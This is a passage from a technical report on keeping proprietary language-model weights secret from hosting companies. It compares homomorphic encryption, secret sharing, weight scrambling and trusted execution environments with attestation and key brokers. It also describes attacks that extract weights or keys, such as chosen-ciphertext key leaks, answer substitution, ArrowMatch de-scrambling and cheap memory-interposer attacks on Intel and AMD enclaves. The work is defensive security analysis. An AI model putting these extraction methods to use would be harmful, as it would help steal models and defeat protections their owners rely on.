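All these times are for one pass over the prompt, which produces the first token of the answer. For later tokens, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reuses encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, as ordinary services do with unencrypted ones, to avoid recomputing them each time. It reports less than 100 seconds per output token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. At 100 seconds each, a 300-token answer would take 8 hours and 20 minutes.

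*LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts homomorphic inference for full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference and calls it impractical for chat-scale models. Cachemir's 100 seconds per token fits that range if an unencrypted token takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. That figure is for Llama-3-8B, which is a small model by current standards.

### The host can still read the weights

Speed aside, these systems do not solve the owner's problem, because they hide the prompt from the host but leave the weights in plaintext. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and state that they do not protect them, which is harmless for an open model like Llama. Yu and colleagues keep the model secret from the user, but their server has it in readable form. *FHEON* (2025) calls this arrangement typical, because the company running the service usually owns or maintains the model.

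Encrypting the prompts does not make it any harder for an outside company hosting the model to copy the weights, and it makes misuse harder for the owner to detect because neither the owner nor the host can read the requests.

*FHEON* could be extended to encrypted weights, but its designers did not pursue this. Encrypting them as well would mean multiplying two ciphertexts at every step where the host now multiplies a ciphertext by a readable weight. In the toy example, let the weight 2 have the ciphertext (687, 45). The host multiplies the pairs (143, 123) and (687, 45) out like two brackets and gets three parts:

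143 × 687 = 98,241, or 241

143 × 45 + 123 × 687 = 90,936, or 936

123 × 45 = 5,535, or 535

Decryption now needs the square of the key: 241 + 936 × 7 + 535 × 49 = 33,008, which reduces to 8. Ciphertexts would grow with every multiplication, so the host uses a special public key to shrink each result back to two parts. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this and similar upkeep often account for most of the computation.

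The slowdown from encryption has shrunk quickly. *FAME* (Xu, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) notes that multiplying two encrypted 64 by 64 tables of numbers could take several tens of seconds on an ordinary processor, about 1,000 times as long as without encryption. *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts* (Cheon, Kang and Lee, 2025) reports multiplying 128 pairs of such tables in 1.08 seconds, or 0.20 seconds when one table in each pair was unencrypted. *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication* (Park, 2025) reports multiplying two encrypted 4,096 by 4,096 tables in 85.2 seconds on a single processor thread. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) finds that encrypted multiplication of square tables is only 4 to 12 times slower than ordinary high-precision multiplication, depending on the case.

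If the ratio of 5.4 that Cheon and colleagues measured carried over to Themis, encrypting the weights would add about 23 seconds per layer. A pass over the prompt would then take around 1,100 seconds, three times as long as now. This is a crude estimate, because they measured small tables and Themis uses large ones in this step. But it suggests that encrypting the weights would further slow a system that is already too slow to be practical.

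Encrypted weights also take up much more memory than unencrypted ones. In the smallest configuration that Xu and colleagues analyse, a ciphertext of 0.43 megabytes holds 4,096 numbers, or about 105 bytes per number. At that rate, the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B would fill 840 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten H100s. Xu and colleagues consider this configuration too small for most real uses.

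### Systems that do encrypt the weights

Several systems have run neural networks with both the data and the weights encrypted. Chen and colleagues classified a handwritten digit in about 1.8 seconds with a three-layer network. *Volley Revolver* (2022) describes a similar small network that processes 32 images at once. *HE-MAN* (2023) lets a cloud server receive the model encrypted, but this makes it run more slowly. *HeLayers* (2020) ran AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, both with readable weights and with encrypted ones. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3-8B.

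For language models, researchers have encrypted only small additions to the weights. LoRA, a popular way to adapt a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small tables beside them. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) uses LoRA to avoid multiplying large encrypted tables, and *Felid* (2026) gives a method for multiplying encrypted LoRA tables by encrypted data. These designs could protect a customer's private adaptation of a public model, but they don't help a developer whose main asset is the original model, because its weights stay readable.

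*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only part of an image-recognition network. It finds a small set of neurons without which the network performs badly, encrypts those, and sends the rest in plaintext to the party that holds the data and does the computing. This reduced time and memory by up to 97 per cent. The method assumes that this party does not have the owner's training data, which it could use to train its own model.

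That assumption would be weak for a language model. A host with most of the weights in plaintext could try to train replacements for the missing ones on the plentiful public text. The host also gets back the decrypted outputs of the encrypted part. If that part were a single layer of weighted sums, a host could enter a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, and the output would reveal the weights for that position. Ren and colleagues assume honest-but-curious parties.

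### Who holds the decryption key

Computing on encrypted weights produces an encrypted answer, which somebody has to decrypt. In ordinary homomorphic encryption, the prompt and the weights must be encrypted under the same key before the host can multiply them, so whoever can decrypt the answer can also decrypt the prompt and the weights.

If the user holds the decryption key, the host can copy the weights by sending them in encrypted form to the user, who decrypts them. The two need to cooperate only once, and a host can also sign up as its own customer. Proxy re-encryption doesn't solve this, because a key that converts the owner's ciphertexts into ones the user can decrypt would convert the weights as well as the answers.

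If the owner holds the key, as in Sander and Tschudin's protocol, the host cannot use its copy of the weights without the owner, who must decrypt every answer. This would give the owner the control that the cloud licence schemes lacked, since it could count the answers or refuse to decrypt them. Decrypting is little work compared with running the model. But the owner has to be online for every answer, and for every token if the host can't pick the next token under encryption. The owner can also read the answers, unless the host or the user masks them first, as Ren and colleagues do by multiplying them by a random number.

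Owners would also have to be careful about sharing decrypted results. Suppose the owner decrypts the toy ciphertext (143, 123) and tells the user that the answer is 4. If the user passes this on, the host can solve 143 + 123·s = 4 to get s = 7, then decrypt every weight. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that a similar attack works on CKKS, because normal decryption releases the error together with the message. *Silenzio* (2025), which concerns training on encrypted data with a different scheme, also warns model owners not to share decrypted results with third parties. An owner can prevent the attack by adding fresh noise to each result before releasing it.

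Noise doesn't help against a malicious host that chooses what to send. The host can send the pair (0, 1), a valid ciphertext that decrypts to 0 + 1 × 7 = 7, which is the secret key. Releasing only the chosen token, not the raw numbers, slows this attack but doesn't stop it. One token from Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. If the host could make the owner decrypt anything, a 65,536-bit key would leak in about 3,900 tokens, or 13 answers of 300 tokens each.

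Chen and colleagues use two keys, one for the user's data and one for the model. The host can multiply ciphertexts made under different keys, and decrypting the result requires both keys. The owner partly decrypts the result and sends it to the user, who completes the decryption, so the owner never sees the answer. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) extends this to a group of model owners, who share one joint key and don't have to create a new one for each client.

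*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes a simple attack on the two-key arrangement. A malicious host replaces the encrypted answer with a piece of the encrypted model. The user's key still protects the contents, so the owner can't tell the difference and partly decrypts the piece as usual. The user then finishes the decryption and has some of the weights. If each reply held 32,768 weights, extracting all 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B would take about 244,000 replies.

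To prevent this, Sperling and Kulkarni let the owner hide test questions in the user's encrypted input. The owner shuffles their positions so the host doesn't know which parts of the calculation are tests. Before the owner helps decrypt the answer, the user must show that the test results are right, using a protocol that hides the real answer from the owner. For a model with 32,000 parameters, they estimate that a cheating host's chance of escaping detection is about 1.5 in 10²⁸, and the tests take up 0.2 per cent of the space for real data. Llama-3-8B has 250,000 times as many parameters, and the owner still has to take part in every answer.

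The owner could instead leave its key in protected hardware on the host's premises. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) combines such hardware with homomorphic encryption for cases where the model owner, the data owner and the cloud do not trust one another.

### Splitting the weights between servers

Secret sharing hides the weights without a decryption key. In the three-digit arithmetic used above, an owner can split a weight of 2 into 871 and 131, which add up to 1002, or 2 when only the last three digits are kept. The owner gives one number to each of two companies.

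Additions are easy, since each company adds its own shares. Multiplying two hidden numbers x and y takes some preparation. The companies start with shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They reveal only the differences α = x − a and β = y − b, and then compute

xy = c + α·b + β·a + α·β

With x = 4, y = 2, a = 3 and b = 5, the companies reveal 1 and −3, and the formula gives 15 + 5 − 9 − 3 = 8. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method between a user and a server for the functions that homomorphic encryption handles badly, such as normalisation, and homomorphic encryption for the rest. A 12-layer model took 77.3 minutes to process a 2,048-token input on one GPU. The server again has the weights in plaintext.

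Splitting the weights into shares held by different companies protects the model only if the companies don't collude. At any time while the model is in use, they could add their shares together and recover all the weights without the owner being able to tell. The companies must also be independent in practice, not just legally, because if both rent machines from the same cloud provider, that provider can read both shares.

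Communication adds to the overhead. Chen and colleagues point out that the amount of data the parties exchange grows with the size of the calculation. PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among three servers, needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B.

### Scrambled weights beside a small protected area

An approach that needs less computation divides the work between a fast, ordinary GPU and a small area of protected hardware, whose memory the host can't read. The GPU does the large multiplications on disguised numbers, and the protected area removes the disguise.

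*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that disguises the user's data in this way. The protected area adds a random mask M to the data E before sending it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W and returns EW + MW, and the protected area subtracts MW. Working out MW takes little computation because the protected area builds each new mask from a fixed set of lists of numbers that the GPU has already multiplied by W. The masks reduced the share of tokens that one attack recovered from over 97.5 per cent to an average of 1.34 per cent. The GPU has the real weights throughout, so Talaria doesn't help an owner who distrusts the host.

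The same trick works less well for hiding the weights. If the owner gave the GPU disguised weights W + N, the protected area would have to subtract EN from the GPU's result. E is different for every token, so the protected area can't compute EN in advance, and computing it takes as much work as computing EW. To save time, N must have a simple structure that makes EN easy to compute, but a simple structure is easier for an attacker to find.

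In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) tested earlier ways of dividing a model between protected hardware and a GPU, and found that an attacker with access to the GPU could often steal much of what the owner meant to protect. Their alternative, TEESlice, trains small private parts and adds them to a public model. Only the private parts need protection, so the GPU can hold the public model openly. They report the same security as keeping the whole model in protected hardware. The method suits an owner who adapts a public model, but a developer who trains a model from scratch has no public part to give to the GPU.

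Other designs put private weights on the GPU after reordering and rescaling the rows of each table. *Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) showed how to undo this. Rescaling a row changes its length but not its direction, and fine-tuning a public model changes most directions only a little. Suppose a row in the public model is (3, 4) and its private version is (3.1, 3.9). The owner multiplies the private row by 5 and moves it, so the attacker finds (15.5, 19.5) elsewhere in the table. This row points less than two degrees away from (3, 4), so the attacker can match the two. Shrinking it to the length of the public row gives about (3.11, 3.91), very close to the private weights.

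Their attack, ArrowMatch, broke all the light scrambling schemes they tested and recovered private weights with over 98 per cent accuracy. They also proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which disguises the directions as well. It withstood ArrowMatch, but a better attack may exist. Breaking CKKS would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers have studied for years, and scrambling schemes like these have no comparable guarantee. ArrowMatch needs a related public model to compare with the private one, so it would not work in this form against a model trained from scratch.

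### What theory rules out

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people can run it but learn nothing from its code. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program.

The proof uses two programs. C contains two secret numbers, α and β, and returns β if the input is α and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as input, runs it on α and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D will almost never guess α, and so will see only zeros. But someone who has the code of C, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1, so the code always reveals something that the outputs do not.

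These programs are contrived, and the theorem does not rule out obfuscating a neural network. But even if a network were obfuscated, a thief could still copy the scrambled model and run it without reading the weights.

Ordinary data can always be copied, but quantum physics rules out any general method for copying an unknown quantum state. Scott Aaronson's 2009 paper *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* proposed using this to protect software. The owner would supply the program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but can't turn into two working copies. Aaronson showed that this is possible in an idealised setting, except for programs that a buyer could reconstruct from their outputs alone. Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa later showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that outside this setting some programs can't be copy-protected even though buyers can't reconstruct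 them from their outputs. To protect a language model this way, the host would need a quantum computer that could store and run the protected model, which is far beyond any existing machine.

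## Releasing the weights only to protected hardware

In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues considered a processor that keeps a program encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but thought it too complex and expensive. Intel and AMD now sell server processors that come close to this, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can work with them. A model's owner can therefore send a host encrypted weights and release the key only after the machine has proved which program it is running.

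Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, even the host's operating system cannot read the area's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the hardware can sign an attestation of the code that is running. The weights are in plaintext inside the area, so the machine can calculate with them at close to normal speed, without the huge slowdown of homomorphic encryption, but the owner has to trust the chip makers.

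Petrlic had a related idea in 2012, in his design for a key store that travels with a program. The key store was a software version of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys and records which software a computer has started. It connected to a virtual TPM at each computing centre, and together they supported a licence check before every run. Unlike protected hardware, however, a TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's working memory, so it can't by itself stop a computing centre from reading a program while it runs.

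### From an encrypted file to a running model

*CryptoTensors*, a file format from Huawei and two Chinese universities, covers the owner's side of the procedure (steps 1 to 3 below). It extends Safetensors, which many developers use to publish open models. Steps 4 to 6 follow the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The owner generates a random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with it. The encryption also produces a tag that reveals any later change to the data.
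2. The owner encrypts all the tensor keys under one master key and stores them in the file's header. Cryptographers call this wrapping the keys.
3. The owner writes the licence conditions as a policy, adds it to the header and signs the header.
4. The host copies the file to its machine and starts the program that will run the model inside a protected area. The hardware measures this program and signs an attestation.
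5. The program sends the attestation to a key broker, a server that releases the master key only if the conditions hold. The broker checks the evidence against the policy and encrypts the master key so that only this program can read it.
6. The program unwraps the tensor keys and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Separate tensor keys let the program decrypt only the tensors it needs. An owner who has adapted a public model can also encrypt just the tensors it changed. The keys and tags add about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for a model with 32 billion weights. Splitting the file is also necessary for very large models, because AES-GCM, the encryption method in the *CryptoTensors* tests, can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes in one piece. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples is slightly over that limit.

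The owner writes the policy in Rego, a language for access rules. It might allow only one approved program to receive the key, only on Intel or AMD processors with current firmware, and only until the end of 2027. The signature on the header stops a host from replacing this policy with a weaker one. The policy can limit how often a host loads the model, but not how many requests the model processes, because the key broker isn't involved in those requests. Limiting them requires a counter inside the protected program.

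The header stays readable so that ordinary software can locate data in the file. It lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor, which reveals much of the model's architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture, like the weights, as secret, so an owner who agrees would have to hide the header too.

### What the file format does without protected hardware

*CryptoTensors* was tested without a protected area. The library decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the plaintext in memory, where a host that has received the master key can read it. While loading a tensor, the test version holds two readable copies, one in its own buffer and one that it passes to Python.

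The speed tests show the same thing indirectly. With vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, a 32-billion-weight model took 112 seconds to load from the encrypted file and 7.6 seconds from an unencrypted one. It then generated text at the same speed, because it was using unencrypted weights. Decryption caused very little of the delay. For one 300-megabyte tensor, it took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data in memory took nearly all the rest.

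The policy doesn't bind the host in this setting either. The software that loads the model enforces part of it, and the host can edit that software to skip the check. The key broker enforces the rest using information the loading software sends about the machine, which the host can make up unless hardware has signed it.

*CryptoTensors* assumes that the attacker has the file but not the keys. It also assumes a trustworthy key broker and leaves connecting to one for future work. Its format stops anyone without a licence from using a downloaded file, and it could have kept outsiders from running a leaked file like Mistral's if the leaker had no key. But a licensed host has the key, so the owner needs the hardware checks in steps 4 and 5.

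### How a machine proves what it is running

Attestation relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. As the protected area starts, the hardware combines the fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the program into one value:

new value = H(old value, H(next component))

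Here H is the hash function. If the host alters any component or loads them in a different order, the final value changes. The hardware signs this value with a key that can be traced to the chip's maker, and the key broker compares it with the value the owner has approved.

The program also generates a new key pair inside the protected area and puts the public key into the signed attestation. The broker encrypts the master key for that public key. These messages pass through the host, which sees the master key only in encrypted form. If the host records a genuine attestation and resends it later from an ordinary computer, it cannot decrypt the reply, because the matching private key never left the protected area. The host also cannot substitute its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

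Computing in protected hardware is commonly called confidential computing. NVIDIA's design for it uses Trustee, an open-source verifier that includes a key broker. The broker can also release other secrets a program needs, such as passwords, under the same conditions as keys.

### Who controls the key broker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the master key. The most convenient is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model, since some of these services already check attestations. But anyone who can edit the service's access policy can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could do this, then find the encrypted weights in storage and decrypt them. The cloud company also has physical and network access to its own key service, so this arrangement does not protect the weights from the company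 itself.

The owner can run the key broker on its own machines instead. The host then can't edit the policy, but the owner has to build a secure server, protect a connection over the internet and check attestations correctly. A mistake in the signature check would let a host substitute its own program and receive the key.

The protected area can also generate the key itself and never send it out, which removes the need for an outside server. But some protected areas have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost when the machine shut down unless the owner kept another protected area running to hold it.

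For an owner mainly worried about the host, running its own broker seems the best of these options in most cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a model needs to load.

A broker cannot control weights after releasing them. If the owner withdraws permission, a server that has already loaded the model can keep running it until somebody restarts the server. The protected program therefore has to check in with the owner and stop if it gets no answer, as Gemini does after 30 minutes on customers' servers.

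### Extending the protection to the GPU

A GPU needs the weights in its own memory to run the model. According to NVIDIA, its first GPUs with a protected mode were the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B100, B200 and B300, also has this mode.

The processor sends the weights to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. In protected mode, the software first encrypts them and places them in a buffer, where the host can read only ciphertext. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a region of its memory behind hardware firewalls, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes. The firewalls block the host's operating system and administrators.

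A firewall stops software from reading the memory but does not encrypt it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, note that the H100 leaves its main memory unencrypted, whereas the protected processors they tested encrypt theirs. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is also unprotected on the H100, so H100s working together have to send their data through the host's processor. Chrapek and colleagues report that Blackwell GPUs encrypt both their memory and NVLink, but no cloud company offered a B100 in protected mode when they ran their tests.

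Blackwell's protection also arrived in stages. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one driver version allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine. Later tests with a newer driver used eight B200s connected by encrypted links. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold roughly 1.46 terabytes, enough for a model of a trillion weights at one byte each. Spreading a larger model over several servers is harder, because protected mode blocks the usual way for GPUs in different servers to exchange data directly.

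### One protected area or two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the whole protected area lies within the GPU. The GPU receives the key directly, and the server's processor only passes on ciphertext it cannot read. The alternative adds a protected area on the processor, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. The GPU-only design leaves the owner less software to audit, because an attacker who controlled the processor would still see nothing useful.

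With NVIDIA's current GPUs, the owner needs to check both the processor and the GPU. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the GPU's protected mode depends on a protected area on the processor. Intel argues for checking both in one attestation because the processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that flows to it. An owner that checked only the GPU could send weights through an ordinary processor whose memory the host can read.

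If a host's GPU has no protected mode, a protected area on the processor can take exclusive control of it, but the data travels between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider this airtight. The owner can also treat a whole virtual machine as the protected area. This is simpler, but it puts an entire operating system inside the boundary, with more places for bugs. Amazon builds the isolating hardware for its Nitro System itself, so an owner that uses it has to trust the same company as host and as hardware maker.

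### What the approved program may do

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program had a forgotten command for exporting weights, it would still pass every check. So the owner has to inspect the code before adding its fingerprint to the approved list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that loads and runs any model it receives. It should contain no secrets, because the host can study the program file. The owner and the host can hold the source code jointly, or publish it so that users can inspect it too. The program should use the weights only to run the model and communicate with the host through one defined channel. That channel carries the model's answers, so an auditor must check that nothing else can pass through it. Since the owner has approved this code, the limits on outgoing data no longer depend on the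 host's network.

Even if the source code is sound, someone could slip in a change while turning it into a runnable program. One remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time, so others can rebuild the published program from source and compare the results. Without one, the owner can use software that compares a finished program with its source, or rely on an outside group that has made that comparison. Programs for running language models also include a lot of third-party code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing whatever the program doesn't need, because any of it could contain a flaw that exposes the weights.

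NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict. It argues that the companies involved don't normally need to read each other's source code if they agree on signed programs, permitted network connections, logging rules and conditions for releasing the key. For the most sensitive work, it still suggests source review or reproducible builds. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the looser requirement matters less to the owner, who supplies the program and already knows what is in it, than to the customer, whose prompts the program might leak.

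### What RAND's security levels require

Pattern Labs and Anthropic base their strictest advice on RAND's five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professionals making a moderate effort, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends the two highest levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

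At those levels, RAND asks for protected hardware that resists physical attacks. The key for the weights must be generated inside the protected area and stay there, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Level 5 adds a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that guard the weights. Protecting the host's memory is of limited use if thieves can copy the unencrypted weights from the owner's storage, so at either level an owner might also restrict its own access, by training the model inside protected hardware or by destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready.

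Current products fall short of this. Memory encryption defeats some physical attacks, such as removing memory modules and reading them elsewhere, but NVIDIA says its design does not protect against physical attack. This is the most relevant gap for an owner that distrusts the host, because the host keeps the machines in its own building. The usual arrangement with an outside key broker also breaks RAND's rule about the key, unless the broker itself runs in protected hardware.

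### How much speed the protection costs

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured how much this protection slows models on processors and GPUs. They ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel servers, using either SGX, which protects a single program, or TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. With the 7-billion-weight model on one processor, SGX reduced the number of tokens per second by about 5 to 6 per cent and TDX by about 6 to 11 per cent. TDX was easier to use, but the owner had to trust more software.

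Larger models did worse. The 70-billion-weight model needed the memory of two processors, and the protection software handled memory across them badly. TDX took longer than the paper's target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is about human reading speed. SGX slowed by up to 230 per cent with two processors, so the paper's charts omit its results.

They also rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud and ran the 7-billion-weight model with vLLM. Protected mode added between 4.4 and 7.5 per cent overhead, and less when the GPU had more work at once. The overhead came from passing data and commands between processor and GPU, while the arithmetic ran at normal speed. For small jobs, the protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected processor, so a processor can be the better choice for a small model with few users. Their GPU tests used only one H100, so the results may not apply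 to models that need several.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s, switching the protection on and off on the same machine so nothing else changed. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field and has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also published some very poor results.

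With the standard version of SGLang, another program for serving models, protected mode cut the speed of an 8-billion-weight model by 34 to 39 per cent. Without protection, SGLang copies each batch of new tokens back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. Protected mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, and GPU utilisation at the heaviest load fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread. On a patched system with one GPU, a 72-billion-weight model typically lost around 1 per cent of its speed, though the worst case they tried lost 6.5 per cent.

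They traced another delay to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because protected mode encrypts the command channel. In a test with vLLM, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The extra time per step was

185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds

Protection increased the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, a difference of 2.28, so the commands account for nearly all of the delay. NVIDIA's software can record a series of commands as a graph and replay it with a single command. In a simplified test program, a protected step took 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one when the processor sent every command separately, but only 4 per cent longer with a graph.

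With several GPUs, encrypting the links between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. The links were 10 to 18 per cent slower, but the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran about 3 per cent slower on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent slower on four when it wrote 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers, the slowdown on eight GPUs rose to 14 per cent, because reading the prompt needs much more traffic between GPUs than writing each new token. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower in most tests.

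*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reported losses of 13 to 27 per cent on two other Blackwell GPUs, the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000. Arithmetic on these GPUs also ran at almost full speed, and the paper attributed the losses to the connection between processor and GPU. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. These results are compatible if most of the loss depends on how well the serving software handles that connection. A service that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need about 3 more at a 3 per cent loss and 64 more at a 39 per cent loss. A host would probably accept the first, but it might well refuse the second or ask the owner to pay for it.

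Loading takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted connection to a GPU, so a 70-gigabyte model would take 7 to 20 seconds to load. The service loads the model only when it starts. They didn't measure attestation or the start of the protected virtual machine, and they didn't test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### What companies offer

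Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is a demanding case because the customer owns the machine. The attacker who matters most to Google is an administrator at the customer's company, who has physical access to the server. Google and NVIDIA announced the arrangement in April 2025, and CIO Dive reported later that year that Google had opened it to its enterprise customers. It runs on B200 systems in protected mode. According to NVIDIA, this protects the model and also keeps outsiders from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data.

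NVIDIA has since published a general design that other developers can follow. The model arrives at the customer's site fully encrypted and runs there in a protected virtual machine. The customer's staff or a contractor operate the servers but get neither the key nor the weights, and the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers. The design protects against administrators who try to read memory, copy unencrypted weights from disks or attach debugging tools. It doesn't protect against flaws in the developer's own program or a corrupt administrator of the key broker, and the operator can still switch the service off.

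Some companies already sell models this way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' recordings encrypted during use in regulated industries. These are brief descriptions by a supplier and do not explain how the companies release their keys. Red Hat and the start-up Tinfoil are developing an open-source version in which the model's owner checks the machine before sending the key, and the user checks the program before sending data. Red Hat described it in 2025 as exploratory work, not a supported product.

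NVIDIA announced a preview of protected virtual machines on Google Cloud with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, which it called the first cloud offer of Blackwell GPUs in protected mode. A model owner can rent such a machine to hide its model and its users' prompts from the cloud provider.

The Canadian developer Cohere uses similar technology mainly for its customers' benefit. In its Model Vault Encrypted service, the customer's software encrypts each request so that only the protected area can decrypt it. According to Cohere's *Security Model* page, Cohere's own staff, the cloud company and other customers cannot read prompts or answers. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks an attestation. The software does the check itself on AMD machines but relies on a separate Intel service on Intel machines, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation* page. Cohere doesn't make the same promise for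 weights, although the protected area should also make it harder for the cloud company to read them. Cohere warns that outsiders can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for.

None of these offers fully protects against attacks on the hardware. Cohere lists side channels and physical attacks on the chips as remaining risks, and NVIDIA excludes both from what its design protects against.

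### What to check before releasing the key

An owner should be able to confirm each of these points before its key broker sends a master key to a host:

1. The attestation comes from genuine hardware with current security updates, and it covers the processor and the GPU together.
2. The GPU is in protected mode. If the model needs several GPUs, the links between them are encrypted, which rules out direct links between H100s.
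3. The program's fingerprint matches a version that the owner has audited and built from source itself.
4. Debug mode is off, and administrators have no way to log in to the protected area. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes the second condition.
5. The program can connect only to the addresses it needs, such as the key broker and the gateway for users' requests. Logs contain no prompts or answers, and no part of the weights.
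6. The host does not control the key broker, and the owner knows exactly who can change the release policy.
7. The broker rejects old versions of the program. Otherwise a host could start a version with a known flaw, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.
8. The master key protects only this model at this host, so that a stolen key does not open copies elsewhere.
9. The program stops when the licence ends or when it has been out of contact with the owner for a set time.
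10. The owner knows who can physically reach the machine and accepts that risk, since an attestation does not show whose building the machine is in.

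## How protected hardware fails and how a copy is traced

A host's staff can open a server, add a part and close it again. Since autumn 2025, researchers have demonstrated four attacks in which a cheap circuit board installed this way defeats the protected areas of Intel or AMD server processors.

### What possession of the server gives the host

The board, called an interposer, sits between the processor and a memory module, so all traffic for that module passes through it. The processor encrypts this traffic, but today's server processors do so deterministically: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that this is weaker than Intel's earlier design for PCs, and that Intel made the change to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

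Suppose the encryption always turns a 7 at a certain address into K4. An eavesdropper who has seen K4 when the value was known to be 7 will recognise every later 7 at that address. This works only for data with few possible values. The processor encrypts sixteen one-byte weights as one block, which has far too many possible values for an eavesdropper to catalogue. A cryptographic key is an easier target, because signing software repeatedly looks up values from a small table.

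Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in the WireTap attack on SGX, Intel's protection for single programs. They attacked third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers took 45 minutes to extract a machine's attestation key, which signs the statements a key broker relies on.

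Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, also for DDR4, for less than 50 euros. The board interferes with memory traffic so that the processor reaches memory that should be off limits. It works on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel's it let the researchers freely read and change SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government agency could do the same without leaving a trace.

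TEE.fail extended the eavesdropping to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertexts from the host.

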